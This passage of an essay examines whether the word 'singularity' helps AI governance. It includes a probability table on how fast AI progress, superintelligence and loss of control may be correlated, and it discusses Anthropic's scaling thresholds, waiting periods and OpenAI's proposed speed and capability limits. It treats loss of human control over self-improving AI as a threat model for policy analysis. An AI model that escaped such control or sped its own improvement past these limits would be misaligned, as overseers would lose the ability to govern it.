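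The last argument for the word is that it warns the public that ordinary planning may fail. Pension funds and transport ministries plan decades ahead on the assumption that the world will keep changing at about the same rate. "AI research may accelerate" sounds like news for specialists, while "singularity" suggests that everybody's plans may be affected. Transpolitica defends such a warning even though it gives no date. If a terrorist connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay, anyone can predict that the explosion will be devastating, even though nobody can predict when it will happen.

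The comparison depends on everyone knowing that the device is a bomb. Transpolitica itself cites the science fiction writer David Brin, who distinguishes a "positive singularity", in which people can choose to share in spectacular advances, from a negative one. The word "singularity" can get the public's attention, but people can't tell from the word alone whether to be hopeful or afraid, or what to do differently.

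### A hypothesis about correlation

The underlying disagreement is about how strongly the claims are correlated. Suppose someone thinks that three of them, speed, height and loss of control, are each 30 per cent likely. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. If they are either all true or all false, it is 30 per cent. The same opinion of each claim can therefore give chances of the full singularity that differ by a factor of about eleven.

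A shared cause gives a result in between. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 25 per cent chance that AI becomes able to do all AI research. If it does, each of the three claims is 90 per cent likely, and if it doesn't, each is 10 per cent likely. Each claim is still 30 per cent likely overall, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

| | Independent | Shared cause | Stand or fall together |
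|---|---|---|---|
| All three claims are true | 2.7% | 18% | 30% |
| At least one is true | 66% | 45% | 30% |
| Loss of control, once speed is confirmed | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Loss of control, once speed is refuted | 30% | 13% | 0% |

The lower half of the table shows that what critics of the word call errors are sometimes reasonable inferences. If the claims share a cause, someone who learns that takeoff will be fast should become much more worried about control, and less worried if it will be slow. The mistake is to assume that the right-hand column is true without showing it. The word "singularity" encourages this mistake because it suggests a single event, which either happens or doesn't. Using it for all the claims therefore assumes that they are correlated, and a speaker who does so should be ready to defend that assumption.

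The second row shows the opposite trend. As the claims become more loosely connected, the full singularity becomes less likely, but it becomes more likely that at least one claim is true. That matters if a single claim coming true would be enough to cause serious harm, as a slow loss of control would be. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities and gets 2.7 per cent has calculated the chance that all the claims are true, which isn't enough reason to stop worrying.

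Correlation can also be negative. Three claims at 30 per cent each could exclude one another, so that the chance of all three being true would be zero. That extreme is unlikely here, but fear of rapid progress could lead governments to regulate AI so strictly that people keep control in the cases where progress would otherwise have been fastest.

Human choices therefore affect how strong the correlation is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He has an obvious interest in saying that a company can build AI safely. But if he is even partly right, good safeguards would weaken the link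 between high capability and loss of control, and using one word for both, as if they were a single event, hides where people can intervene.

The evidence so far covers only a small part of the cluster of claims. METR's measurements suggest that acceleration and feedback went together at Anthropic in 2026, whereas Google DeepMind reported heavy use of AI without acceleration. Neither result shows how closely those claims are tied to height or to loss of control. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, separates them in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026). He accepts that thousands of AI agents now work fairly productively inside the leading companies, but says the step from there to extinction "feels very religious". He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 many people in AI safety warned of dangers that did not arrive when predicted. This is a fair reason to distrust their dates, but a weaker reason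 to doubt that more capable systems would be harder to control.

### A threshold for faster progress

A company or government that makes a rule has to say when it applies, so rules are a good test of whether the word "singularity" is useful. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) is the company's own set of rules for matching safeguards to its models' capabilities. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0, from February 2026, described the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

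Readers pointed out that this could mean AI doubling either the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of research labour, as in Cotra's calculation, doubling the labour makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes four times the labour. A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity long before it doubled the pace of progress.

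In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic could not have written this threshold with "singularity" in place of a doubled pace, because nobody could have asked which kind of doubling it meant and outsiders would have had nothing to measure. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is at least relevant to the threshold, though it uses a later baseline than the threshold's 2018 to 2024.

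Applying a numerical threshold still requires judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The November decision also depended partly on a forecast. The stated quantity is still useful because it lets outsiders say what they think the company got wrong, even when they can't settle the matter.

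### A waiting period

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". As a first experiment, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research on improving future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

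In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he needs to stop the car. Häggström supposes that AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add up to only twelve weeks.

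If one generation of improvement takes about three months, a 14-day wait makes it at most 15 per cent longer, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would make it 67 to 100 per cent longer. The true delay would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait. Häggström is right that the current promise would barely slow a rapid explosion, though a legal wait of 90 days could slow it considerably.

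In the mathematical sense, a permanent 14-day wait would prevent a singularity, because Ord's generation times could never fall below 14 days. If a law required companies only to "prevent the singularity" in this sense, they could comply with a delay that leaves nearly all the danger in place. Häggström could criticise the real promise because it contains a number that he could show to be too small.

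### A statement without a number

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Clark, who printed the full text, noted that the chief scientists of several companies signed it.

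The signatories gave no threshold. They warned of a real risk that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". That sentence combines speed, unpredictability and loss of control, much as "singularity" does, so they could have used the word there with little change in meaning. But the sentence would have been somewhat less precise, and some people who dislike Kurzweil would probably have declined to sign.

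The request itself is different because it concerns automated AI development. A government can pace this activity, though not an event, because companies carry it out in data centres with a known amount of computing power. The signatories also said that nobody can predict exactly how much automation will speed up progress, so people who disagree about an intelligence explosion could sign the same text. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise says that "AI acceleration" may one day be so high that the world will need to slow the advance. OpenAI didn't say how high, and the statement will need a figure before anyone can turn it into a rule.

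In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws made a similar request, calling on the companies to agree on a framework for pacing development until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability (New York State Assembly, 2026). That condition compares two rates, but there is no accepted measure of progress on safety, so it would be difficult to show that the condition had been met.

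### Limits on how fast and how far

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people should evolve over time. They also wanted developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. On the podcast a week later, Altman called limits on "how fast and how far" self-improvement goes more important than a rule letting everybody use a model before its maker uses it for automated research.

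Limiting "how fast" AI advances is different from limiting "how far" it advances. If a law capped the pace of AI progress at its 2024 level but set no ceiling, companies could still build superintelligence, only later. With a ceiling slightly above human ability but no speed limit, AI could reach the ceiling in a month, leaving hospitals, courts and armies only that month to adapt. Altman used "singularity" in the same interview, but he could not have stated his proposal with it, because the word does not distinguish between the two limits.

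The proposal still needs a measure. OpenAI refers to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has urged rival companies to adopt it as a common benchmark. Perplexity is precise but only partly suited to this purpose. It misses much of what models learn after pretraining, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became far more capable. The proposed limit is also relative to people, but no perplexity score corresponds to human ability at research or persuasion.

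The education technologist Stephen Downes is blunter. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), he calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that nothing in the two principles as they stand would stop a particular model. But a regulator could add numbers to them, and critics could then argue about whether those numbers were too high.

A proposal can also be strict without a measured threshold. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* quotes an October 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until development had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably. This proposal depends on the height claim alone, so it would also apply to a superintelligence that took fifty years to build. A ban on "the singularity"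 would leave unclear whether such a slow project was legal.

### Narrower words can blur too

Replacing "singularity" with a technical term such as "recursive self-improvement" does not guarantee clarity. That phrase already has at least two meanings. Parekh uses it for AI models helping to build better models, faster and faster, while Sanders uses it for AI that improves its own intelligence without human input. The phrase has also drawn criticism. After Anthropic called in 2026 for the option of a pause, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, complained that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "'recursive self-improvement' hype train", Scientific American reports.

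The difference between Parekh's and Sanders's meanings would matter to any official enforcing a rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a leading developer's proposal that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation should measure recursive self-improvement. Under Parekh's meaning, the agency would find it at several companies today. Under Sanders's, it would find none as long as people still contributed to the research, however fast AI was improving. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* says the company wants people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". If they did, OpenAI could double its pace of improvement every year without ever having to report recursive self-improvement in Sanders's sense.
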